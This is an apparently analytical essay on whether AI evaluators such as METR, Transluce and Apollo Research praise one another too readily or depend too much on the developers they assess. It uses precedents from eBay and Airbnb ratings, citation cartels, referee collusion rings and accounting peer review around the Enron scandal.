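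In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. It said that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers, and that buyers were more afraid than ever to be honest. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) followed about 15,000 users from 2006 to 2009. Among users who mostly sold, the share of positive public ratings they received immediately fell by about 0.7 percentage points, as buyers began to report bad sales they would previously have kept to themselves.

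Then the anonymous star ratings rose, from an average of 4.71 to 4.76. Nearly every seller scored between 4.3 and 4.9, so the increase was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved about three times as much as those above it. They were no more likely than before to leave eBay, so Klein and colleagues concluded that they had started to treat customers better. The study had no comparison group of sellers who kept the old rules, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as a general drift towards higher ratings, and found little support for them.

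Fear of retaliation misled buyers and may also have let sellers be careless. AI evaluators could have the same problem. An evaluator who expects no public criticism from colleagues has less reason to check a result twice, even if everyone's praise is sincere.

### Airbnb's experiment

The studies of eBay's data compare different periods or different kinds of rating, but Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other after a stay, ran a randomised experiment. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014. In the control group, Airbnb posted each review as soon as someone submitted it. In the treatment group, it hid the first review until the other person had also submitted one or a fixed time had passed, so nobody in that group could answer a review in kind.

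The effect on ratings was small. The share of guests who gave five stars fell from 74 to 73 per cent, and the share who wrote something negative in their review rose from about 13 to 14 per cent. About 3 per cent of the hosts' reviews were negative in both groups. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), a summary of the experiment for marketers, reports that guests' average rating fell by 0.25 per cent.

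The average changed little because reciprocity had been producing both undeserved praise and undeserved criticism, and the larger effects of removing each partly cancelled out. Guests gave more three- and four-star ratings, as one would expect if some had been inflating their reviews to stay on good terms with hosts. But they gave 31 per cent fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer punish a host for a lukewarm review.

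Hiding the reviews also led people to write more of them. Hosts became about 10 per cent more likely to leave one, apparently because they were curious to see what the guest had said. Hiding reviews had the opposite effect among the students in Cologne, so whether it reduces the number of reviews seems to depend on the setting.

Fradkin and colleagues found that the more honest reviews did not reduce adverse selection, in which bad sellers survive because buyers can't tell them from good ones. A one-percentage-point change in the share of five-star reviews was probably too small to make many guests book elsewhere.

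An earlier change at RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, also had little effect on average ratings, but it made the two sides' ratings more independent. In May 2005, the site began hiding ratings until both were in or two weeks had passed. Bolton and colleagues looked at 192,392 of its transactions and found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. Before the change, a reader could largely predict one side's rating from the other's, so the second rating added little information.

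Missing reviews may matter more than traded ones. In a second Airbnb experiment, Holtz and Fradkin studied guests who had gone many days without reviewing their host. Airbnb offered half of them a $25 coupon for a review. The offer raised the share who wrote one by 70 per cent and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, whereas hiding reviews lowered it by one point. The two experiments covered different groups of guests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the evidence from eBay that people with a complaint often leave no feedback.

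### Journals and referees

Scientists also trade approval, sometimes through journal citations. Universities and funders often judge a journal by its impact factor, the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. If the editors of two journals each publish articles that cite dozens of the other's recent papers, both impact factors go up, regardless of the quality of the papers.

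Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in 2013 that several Brazilian medical journals had published articles with hundreds of references to papers in one another's pages. One of the editors acknowledged that the purpose was to raise the journals' impact factors. Thomson Reuters, which then calculated impact factors, suspended four of the Brazilian journals from its rankings for a year, along with ten others it had caught in similar patterns. It could catch them because it had a complete record of who had cited whom and could look for pairs of journals with implausibly many citations between them, but nobody has a comparable record of praise.

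In computer science, the big conferences matter as much as journals, and referees decide which papers get in without being told who wrote them. This should make it hard to return a favour, but *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes how groups of researchers managed it at a conference on artificial intelligence and machine learning. Members of a ring submitted papers and secretly told each other the titles. Conferences receive so many papers that organisers let referees say which ones they would like to review. Each member asked for the others' papers and concealed the connection, and some used duplicate accounts to improve their chances of getting them. They then wrote glowing reviews and put pressure on referees who disagreed. A few temporarily changed the names they used in the online discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for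 supporting weak papers.

*Spy*'s layout could catch only direct swaps, not loops in which one person praises a second, the second praises a third, and the third praises the first. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021), a paper on how to assign referees so that no such loop can form, notes that every paper in a loop has a high chance of acceptance regardless of its merit. If AI evaluators were trading praise, a search for reciprocal pairs could miss most of it.

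Littman did not name the conference because he thought doing so would cause more harm than good. As a result, outsiders can't check the story or work out how common such rings are. The journal editors and the referees also made deliberate arrangements. Their cases show how badly a procedure can fail when reviewers set out to cheat, but they are a poor guide to what friendly colleagues do out of habit.

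### How accounting firms reviewed each other

Accounting is the closest precedent, because accountants formally vouched for other accountants and the public relied on the result. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. For about 25 years, those firms also checked one another. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up the system in 1977, when members of Congress were threatening to regulate auditors directly. A review worked roughly like this:

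1. Once every three years, the firm chose a reviewer, usually another accounting firm, and paid for the work.
2. The reviewers read the firm's quality-control policies, which covered matters such as training, supervision and checks for conflicts of interest.
3. They picked a sample of finished audits and went through the working papers to see whether the staff had followed those policies and the profession's standards.
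4. They issued an opinion. An unmodified or "clean" opinion meant that the system gave reasonable assurance of good work. A modified opinion made an exception for some significant weakness, and an adverse one meant that the system as a whole was inadequate.
5. They listed lesser faults in a separate letter, and the firm replied in writing.
6. A committee of the profession considered the documents and placed them in a public file.

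The accounting profession's standards barred a firm from reviewing the firm that had most recently reviewed it. But by 1998 mergers had left only five very large firms, and hardly any other firm had the staff to review one of them. Each of the five knew that another would review it before long. They also competed for clients, which gave them a reason to review each other harshly.

The Public Oversight Board, a small body whose members came mostly from outside the profession, supervised the system. It was meant to be an outside check, but it depended on the profession for money. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for an inquiry the board had planned into whether the big firms were obeying the independence rules.

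### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five, audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned about $1 million a week from Enron in audit and consulting fees in the year before the company collapsed, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its earnings.

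By coincidence, Deloitte & Touche had just finished its latest peer review of Andersen, as Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001) reported the next day. Deloitte decided to do more checks, and Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, agreed to extend the review to other offices, including the Houston office that had handled Enron. The Public Oversight Board sent three or four of its staff to watch.

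At the start of January 2002, Andersen announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte. By Andersen's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte looked at 240 audits for the year to 31 August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Andersen called it the most extensive peer review in its history. Deloitte would not comment at first. It had also carried out Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems.

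Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticised how Andersen had documented some of its procedures, its communications with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. These criticisms did not change the overall opinion.

Deloitte's clean opinion is more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because it concerned Andersen's firm-wide system of quality control, which can be reasonable even when one team has gone badly wrong. But Deloitte had grounds for suspicion before the problems with Enron's accounts became public. In June 2001, Andersen had paid a $7 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. The phrase "reasonable assurance" was also badly misleading for the opinion's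 readers, who wanted to know whether they could rely on Andersen's audits.

None of these reports shows that Deloitte was doing Andersen a favour. Deloitte may have honestly followed a procedure that wasn't designed to catch a failure like Enron, and to an outsider that would look the same as leniency.

There is better evidence that reviewers of the big firms often held back criticism. In January 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* described a draft report by SEC staff on peer reviews of the five firms. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), the staff wrote that reviewers often found what the staff considered major mistakes, but often ignored them in their final assessments. The SEC dropped the report after Harvey Pitt, who had been a lawyer for all five firms and their trade association, became chairman in August 2001. A spokeswoman said that the report "just petered out",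 and no specific evidence showed that Pitt had stopped it.

Accounting firms sometimes reviewed their rivals thoroughly. When PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed KPMG, it found many violations of auditing standards, including five audits that the SEC said should have been declared invalid because KPMG had conflicts of interest with the clients. CFO reported that a letter about the review called the findings the worst for a large firm in 15 years. If the SEC staff were right, reviewers often softened their criticism later, when they had to turn a list of faults into a single verdict. Anyone checking AI evaluators for leniency should therefore compare the details of a review with its overall verdict.

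### Why Congress took over

The accountants' system ended after the Enron scandal. In January 2002 Pitt proposed a new oversight body, and the Public Oversight Board, which thought he had ignored it, voted to dissolve itself. In June a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Later that month WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to an accounting fraud of several billion dollars. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

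Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the next month. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) treats the act as the end of the profession's traditional self-regulation. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has its own full-time inspectors. The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants by profession. Publicly traded companies pay for most of the board's budget through a compulsory fee, so accounting firms can't cut off that funding. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years, and the firms have no say in who inspects them.

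The trading of favours was only one of Congress's complaints about the old system of peer review. A firm picked and paid its own reviewer, the supervising board had little power, and firms that did badly rarely suffered much for it. After Enron, investors also no longer believed the reviews, so their actual quality hardly mattered. Accountants would call this a loss of independence in appearance.

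### Were the old reviews worth anything?

Economists have since found that the old peer reviews were better than their reputation. Hilary and Lennox (2005) tested whether clients responded to the reviews of accounting firms. They found that firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost clients after modified or adverse ones, and concluded that the opinions had given clients credible information about the firms' quality.

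The result does not show that the opinions were accurate, since clients can also react to unreliable signals. But the clients were companies with experience hiring auditors and money at stake, so they would probably have learned to ignore uninformative opinions.

Lennox and Pittman (2010) showed that the new regulator, the PCAOB, also found peer review reports useful. It used them to decide which firms to inspect first, and they steered it towards the weaker ones. They also found that clients did not seem to treat the PCAOB's own reports as a useful guide to quality. One likely reason is that the law keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Many firms left the peer review programme once PCAOB inspections began, so in some respects the public may now know less about a given firm's quality than it did when firms reviewed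 each other.

Other research supports the critics. Several studies found that the verdict depended significantly on who did the reviewing, according to a 2016 LSE Business Review summary of Löhlein's literature survey. Reviewers gave harsher opinions when they competed directly with the firm under review, and firms switched reviewers strategically. In a 2012 paper, Divya Anantharaman compared peer reviews with PCAOB inspections of the same firms and pointed to firms' freedom to pick friendly reviewers as part of the reason their results sometimes differed.

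The competitors may have been the honest reviewers, since they knew the business well and had no reason to be kind. But if a bad opinion drives clients away from a firm, as Hilary and Lennox found, a local rival could gain some of them by writing one. Friendly and hostile reviewers can both be wrong, and the system was worse than it needed to be because the firm under review chose which kind it got.

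Both groups of findings can be true. Opinions could separate good firms from bad ones on average, even if a well-connected firm could improve its result by choosing its reviewer carefully. The evidence from markets and accounting therefore supports a moderate form of the second premise. Reciprocity makes favourable reviews less informative, sometimes much less, but readers can still learn something from them.

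### What made reciprocity harmful

Reciprocity did the most damage when people could see how they had been reviewed before reviewing in return. eBay sellers could match a buyer's rating because it was already visible, and the correlation between ratings on RentACoder collapsed once neither side could see the other's first. AI evaluators are in a similar position to the eBay sellers because they publish under their own names at different times, so each knows who has praised or criticised it before deciding how to respond. But no event like a completed sale prompts both sides to comment, and an evaluator can usually ignore a compliment without anyone noticing.

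eBay buyers left polite feedback out of fear, because a seller could retaliate by damaging their record in a few seconds. An AI evaluator that resents a critic could likewise criticise the critic's next report or stop sharing methods. Either would hurt in a field this small, but the critic could answer in public, and readers could judge who had the better argument. A developer can make a stronger threat, because it can withdraw the access an evaluator needs to do its work.

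Accounting firms chose their reviewers, but AI evaluators mostly don't choose which colleagues comment on their work. The problem of choosing one's own reviewer therefore arises mainly when evaluators assess developers, who usually have to agree to the assessment. A developer that dislikes every available evaluator may even be able to do without one, whereas Andersen had to be reviewed by someone every three years.

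Finally, it mattered whether outsiders could check what the group was doing. Thomson Reuters could count the Brazilian journals' citations, but before 2002 no body funded independently of the accountants routinely re-examined their audits. AI evaluations are easier to check when outsiders can repeat the tests on a public model, but much of what an embedded evaluator sees is as confidential as Andersen's working papers were. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models, but they do not inspect other evaluators' work as the PCAOB inspects that of accounting firms.

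## Where AI evaluators vouch for one another

The argument against mutual praise starts from the premise that AI evaluators publicly praise one another. The simplest test is *Spy*'s method of finding one evaluator who praises a second, then checking whether the second praises the first. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that staff of several evaluators signed, contains no such exchange of praise. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a blog post about the evaluators' ties, contains none either, although Bak-Coleman is a severe critic and would have had good reason to include one.

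Two documents are a small sample, and evaluators also comment on each other's work in interviews, acknowledgements and social media posts. A thorough search of those might well find some pairs, though chance alone would produce a few, as it did among the thirty imaginary writers. For now, the evidence for the first premise is indirect. Evaluators have formed a membership body, written a standard together, shared authors, board members and funders, and cited one another.

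### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The speakers at its public launch in San Diego came from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, the University of Illinois and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants every leading AI developer to undergo outside audits. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, is dated 4 December 2025.

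Bak-Coleman counts twelve members of the Forum and discusses four: METR, Transluce, a standards organisation called Guidelight, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. He quotes the Forum's stated purpose, to advance the "rigor, credibility, and impact of independent AI evaluations".

The Forum describes its members as "leading research organizations", and Transluce's invitation to the launch called them "leading independent AI evaluation organizations working in the public interest". This praise applies to all the members as a group, so it would not show up in a search for pairs of organizations that praise each other.

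Most professional bodies describe their members in this way, and readers probably ignore the word "leading". The word "independent" matters more, since independence is the main reason to listen to an outside evaluator. Bak-Coleman rightly objects that organisations cannot establish their independence by asserting it, and twelve of them asserting it together adds little.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

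The Forum published its letter on 18 September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company heads had called for embedded evaluators. The signatories wanted all the leading developers to host them, on at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
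2. Each developer hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The developer can redact material only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings are unflattering.
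5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, and can talk to staff one to one.

The specific prohibitions in the first condition all concern developers. The general duty to disclose conflicts could cover close ties to another evaluator, but the letter does not mention such ties. The fourth condition covers only retaliation by companies, though a colleague who resents a bad review could also retaliate.

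The second condition is the most useful for preventing mutual leniency. Suppose three evaluators examine the same developer with the same access and publish separately. If one overlooks a serious problem that the other two report, readers will notice. The omission would be much harder to notice if the three agreed on a joint statement first.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out, and Transluce later put the number above 200. All signed in a personal capacity. They included Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and staff from METR and SecureBio. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed, as did Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI's powers, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Such a varied group is unlikely to be a circle of friends trading favours.

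The evaluators among them did have an interest in the outcome, since developers who followed the advice would give evaluators more access and more work. Apollo Research had the same interest when it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) eleven days later. Apollo argued that testing only nearly finished models is not enough, and mentioned that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself. The argument seems sound, but evaluators' agreement that more of them are needed should not count for much on its own.

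### AEF-1 and its first adopters

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, such as enough access to the model and control over the analysis. In its letter, the Forum recommends AEF-1 as an example of good terms and notes its "early adoption", with links to an evaluation by Transluce, a risk report by METR and a set of principles from SecureBio.

Kalkar and colleagues' citation for AEF-1 includes Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi as authors. All three signed the letter, which gives their affiliations as Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively. So staff from three evaluators helped write a standard, the three evaluators adopted it, and the same staff then signed a letter that presented the adoption as progress.

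This is close to the invented case of Alder and Birch, who wrote a standard together and then announced that both complied with it. The real case is milder because the letter mentions that the three organisations adopted AEF-1, which anyone can confirm, and does not call their work good. It would also have been odd for the authors' employers to ignore the standard. But "early adoption" suggests that AEF-1 has persuaded people, and its adoption by three organisations that helped to write it is very weak evidence of that.

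Use of AEF-1 by outsiders would be better evidence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, took their criteria for adequate access, computing power and time partly from AEF-1. They also noted that the standard is limited because it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to carry out an assessment. Many of the African projects they studied did not control the models, computers or money they relied on, which is a more basic problem than the ones AEF-1 addresses. This endorsement is more informative than plain praise. Even so, Robert Trager, one of the paper's seven authors, also signed the Forum's letter, and completely unconnected experts are hard to find in a field this small.

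A shared standard can also help critics. METR filled in AEF-1's checklist for its May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI among other developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the completed checklist omits one contributor's recent departure from OpenAI. The checklist covers only current jobs, so the omission was a gap in the standard rather than a breach of it. Bak-Coleman could spot the gap because METR had publicly answered a fixed set of questions. It would have been harder to spot if the evaluator had chosen for itself what to disclose.

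### Joint papers and borrowed tests

Evaluators write papers together as well as standards. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, introduced *Frontier AI Auditing* as a "megapaper" with co-authors at dozens of organisations. Having so many authors makes it hard to find a reviewer. Scientific journals often avoid choosing an author's recent collaborators as referees, and applying that practice here would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

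A long list of authors can also make a result look better confirmed than it is. Nine national governments and the European Union run the institutes in an international network for AI evaluation (UK AISI, 2026), and some of these institutes test models together. Adan and colleagues looked at who did what in the network's three published joint exercises. In one from 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, including its main testing and analysis. The published record does not show Kenya running any models.

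The Kenyan staff earned their credit as co-authors, but their names on the report do not show that Kenya had checked the results or could have repeated the tests. In the Bayes' rule example, five reviewers who judged a report separately gave much stronger evidence than one reviewer whose judgment four others repeated. Readers of a joint evaluation therefore need to know who ran the tests as well as who signed the report.

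Using another evaluator's tests is a more serious form of approval than praising them, because bad tests would weaken one's own findings. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, notes that the British and American government institutes used tasks from METR when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This suggests that the institutes respected METR's work, and there is no sign that they wanted anything in return.

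Borrowing tests saves a lot of effort and makes results easier to compare, but it can also lead several evaluators to make the same mistake, even if none of them is biased. If a flaw in a METR task made models look less capable than they were, METR and both institutes could all report reassuring results, and a reader might mistake these for three independent confirmations.

### Shared people and funders

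Rajiv Dattani is connected to at least three evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman reports that he sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which the technology news site The Decoder lists among the funders of AVERI. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by the time of The Decoder's report.

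If either METR or AVERI publicly assessed the other's work, this would be a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition. Its severity would depend on how much of AVERI's money came from the company and whether Dattani had any say in the assessment. Neither Bak-Coleman nor The Decoder describes any praise resulting from these ties.

In a post of 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman maps many such connections between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about risks from AI. He cites a source for each connection. A second, simpler map adds the billionaires who fund the charities and invest in the companies. He concludes that charities with money from AI investors have created many of the supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three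 kinds of organisation.

Bak-Coleman's example of this movement is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight. Hedley co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman says effective altruist donors have funded both the Georgetown centre and the forecasting institute.

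Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it, so he asks readers to report any errors. Readers who rely on a particular line should check its source.

The map also has no comparison group. Twelve organisations that specialise in cancer trials or nuclear safety would probably share many funders and former employees too, so without a similar map of another field, it is hard to say whether the evaluators are unusually close. Some of the details are also weak evidence, such as Bak-Coleman's remark that many members' websites have an "oddly consistent style", which may only reflect a shared taste in designers.

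Maps like this can make members look more closely connected than they are. Twelve members make 66 possible pairs. If a single foundation supported eight members, 28 pairs, or 42 per cent, would share a funder, even if the eight had never spoken to each other. A change in that foundation's plans could create or remove all 28 connections.

A shared funder could make evaluators either kinder or harsher to each other. An evaluator might hesitate to criticise a colleague's project if the donor who paid for it also pays the evaluator's salaries. But organisations that apply to the same donor also compete for its money, and accounting firms reviewed their direct competitors more harshly. The map cannot show which effect is larger, because it records ties and not what evaluators wrote about each other.

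The map is better evidence about independence in appearance. Bak-Coleman quotes a test from METR's own policy, in which staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many people would, and compares the evaluators to environmental groups funded by an oil industry charity. The comparison seems strongest for ties between evaluators and AI companies. Ties among evaluators are more like those between the autofiction novelists, who had good reasons to know each other but whose praise for each other still deserves slightly less trust.

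Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. Shared beliefs could lead evaluators to overlook the same things, but they don't explain dishonest praise well, because people who share a belief often praise each other's work sincerely.

### Citations

Bak-Coleman also counted 39 references in AEF-1, nearly all of them about AI and around a third of them self-citations.

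Thirteen self-citations out of 39 would be a striking proportion for a single author in a large field, but several of the main organisations in a small field wrote this standard. Whether the proportion is high therefore depends on what counts as a self-citation and how much of the relevant literature those organisations produced. If citing any Forum member counts, and members wrote a quarter of the work worth citing, then choosing without favouritism would produce about 10 self-citations, only slightly fewer than 13. If members wrote a tenth of it, the expected number would be about four, and 13 would look a lot like self-promotion. The members' true share is unknown but probably large, since few other groups have had the access to test unreleased models.

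Bak-Coleman's more serious complaint about the references is that AEF-1 does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, particularly medicine, where researchers have studied for decades how industry influences results. A group that mostly reads its own members' work may never learn that someone else has already solved its problem. This can happen even when members do each other no favours, and outsiders are more likely to notice it.

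Citations between evaluators are also easy to find. Apollo's article on embedded evaluators links to two METR publications, one arguing that models can be dangerous before release and the other about the risks of developers' internal use. Apollo cites them to support particular points and does not compliment METR. Such citations show that one evaluator found another's argument useful, which is to be expected when they work on the same problem. The citations would be suspicious only if evaluators cited each other's weak work and ignored better work by outsiders, and nobody can tell whether that is happening by counting citations.

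### Criticism

Some evaluators criticise their own field, which should be rare if they were trading praise or avoiding conflict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* includes a warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues from several evaluators wrote that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. They added that public reports often leave out important details of the method, which makes independent verification "nearly impossible".

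These are serious criticisms, and they apply to the critics' own organisations or close colleagues, but they name no one. It is safer for an evaluator to call the field's reports too vague than to say so about a particular colleague's latest report and perhaps lose a friend. Better evidence against a club norm would be a published review in which one evaluator identifies a mistake in another's work and the other has to correct it.

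Because public reports lack detail, a shortage of failed replications is also hard to interpret. An evaluator that wanted to repeat a colleague's test might not have the prompts, the scoring rules or access to the same version of the model. Failed replications would be scarce whether evaluators were being kind to their colleagues or had no means of checking their work. On eBay, researchers could count the buyers who had completed a purchase and left no rating, but nobody knows how many evaluators have privately examined a colleague's result and decided not to comment.

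People outside the evaluators' circle have been blunter. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by outside assessors they have selected. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would give the public better evidence than evaluators' opinions of each other. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

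Even Open Philanthropy, a sympathetic funder, wrote in its call for proposals to improve evaluation that tests of what models can do "are not on track for the role they are expected to play".

Honest evaluators can share a bad method. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI companies chose how to spend their budgets partly in response to published test scores, while customers valued a somewhat different mix of abilities from the one tested. In the simulation, keeping test questions private, a common remedy for companies training their models to the test, narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The model is highly simplified and has only one evaluator, so it can't show what happens when evaluators praise each other. But it illustrates a kind of mistake that evaluators could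 all make sincerely, and that a critic with different assumptions would be more likely to find.

METR's time horizons would be a good subject for criticism from other evaluators, because many people use them to judge how fast AI is improving. The figures depend on which tasks METR chose and how long its skilled people took to do them. If those people took three times as long on every task as a typical professional would, every time horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would not change. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, models would reach any given horizon about eleven months later than METR's figures implied (7 × log₂ 3 ≈ 11).

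An error that grew with task length would matter more. If METR's people were about as fast as other professionals on short tasks but much slower on long ones, the measured horizons would grow faster than the true ones, and METR would have overestimated the speed of progress. Another evaluator could check for both errors by timing its own people on a sample of METR's tasks. The British and American institutes would be well placed to do this because they have already used some of those tasks.

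## Evaluators' dependence on developers for access, staff and money

Evaluators depend on the developers they assess for things such as access to unreleased models, and some also take developers' money or hope to work for them. This dependence is a simpler explanation for any leniency towards developers than the one supposed by the argument against mutual praise, that kindness among evaluators makes them lenient. Evaluators would be just as dependent on developers if they never praised one another.

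METR is the most useful example because it works closely with several developers and publishes a good deal about its ties to them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators that he said AI companies should admit, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR has disclosed several of the ties that Gyges lists, but their effect on METR's judgement is Gyges's inference.

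### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR can't do its most important work without developers' consent. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies use them. Working with four companies gives METR some protection, because it could carry on if one of them withdrew access. But much of its recent work concerns Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page lists ten assessments of an individual developer's models or safety work between October 2025 and early November 2026, and seven are about Anthropic.

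An evaluator who expects to ask a developer for access again next year has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible words, even if the developer has made no threat. Similarly, fear of retaliation kept eBay buyers polite in their feedback, although sellers rarely had to retaliate.

SE Gyges argues that METR's staff will know that Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice". The published terms suggest that it could, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions nothing that would prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The article reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it decides which details are sensitive enough to remove.

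METR's staff may soften their findings as a result, but that is a guess, and there is some reason to doubt it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic still let METR's staff in for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up its research, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. So METR kept its access after at least one critical review. Anthropic might react differently to a finding that delayed a product, which would cost it much more than criticism of a report.

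Anthropic would also have something to lose by breaking with METR after a harsh report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But as Anthropic describes it, the pledge is to work with outside auditors or evaluators in general, not METR in particular. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Having more evaluators makes it more likely that someone will report a problem, but it also makes each of them easier to replace.

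A developer that chooses its evaluators can get lenient findings even if none of them changes their judgement to please it. Suppose ten honest evaluators disagree about a safety argument, with six finding it sound and four unsound. If the developer picks three at random, the chance that all three approve is about 17 per cent (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8). If it can guess their views, it can pick three who will approve. The public would then read three sincere endorsements without learning that four other evaluators found the argument unsound.

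### Free model usage

METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from them, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are small pieces of text, and developers measure and charge for the use of their models by the token.

SE Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell. Gyges thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its supply, but is certain it never would. METR's funding page doesn't list a value for the tokens, so Gyges's figure is a guess.

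How much the free tokens compromise METR depends on how it uses them. If METR uses them to test the supplier's own model, the supplier is doing little more than giving it access for the test. If METR uses them for its own research, they are a kind of gift, because it would otherwise have to pay for them from donations. In the eleven-week assessment, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. That seems closer to access than to a gift, since the analysis was part of the assessment.

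METR could probably afford to buy some of what developers now give it for free. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The threat of losing access is more serious, because METR can't buy an unreleased model from anyone else.

### Evaluators who charge

Apollo Research thinks developers should pay. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should model itself on larger, well-established industries and that evaluators deserve fair compensation. It generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a market price, at least until better arrangements become possible. It also sets itself four rules:

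- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Outside those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular finding, but the developer can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. Arthur Andersen faced the same risk of being replaced as Enron's auditor.

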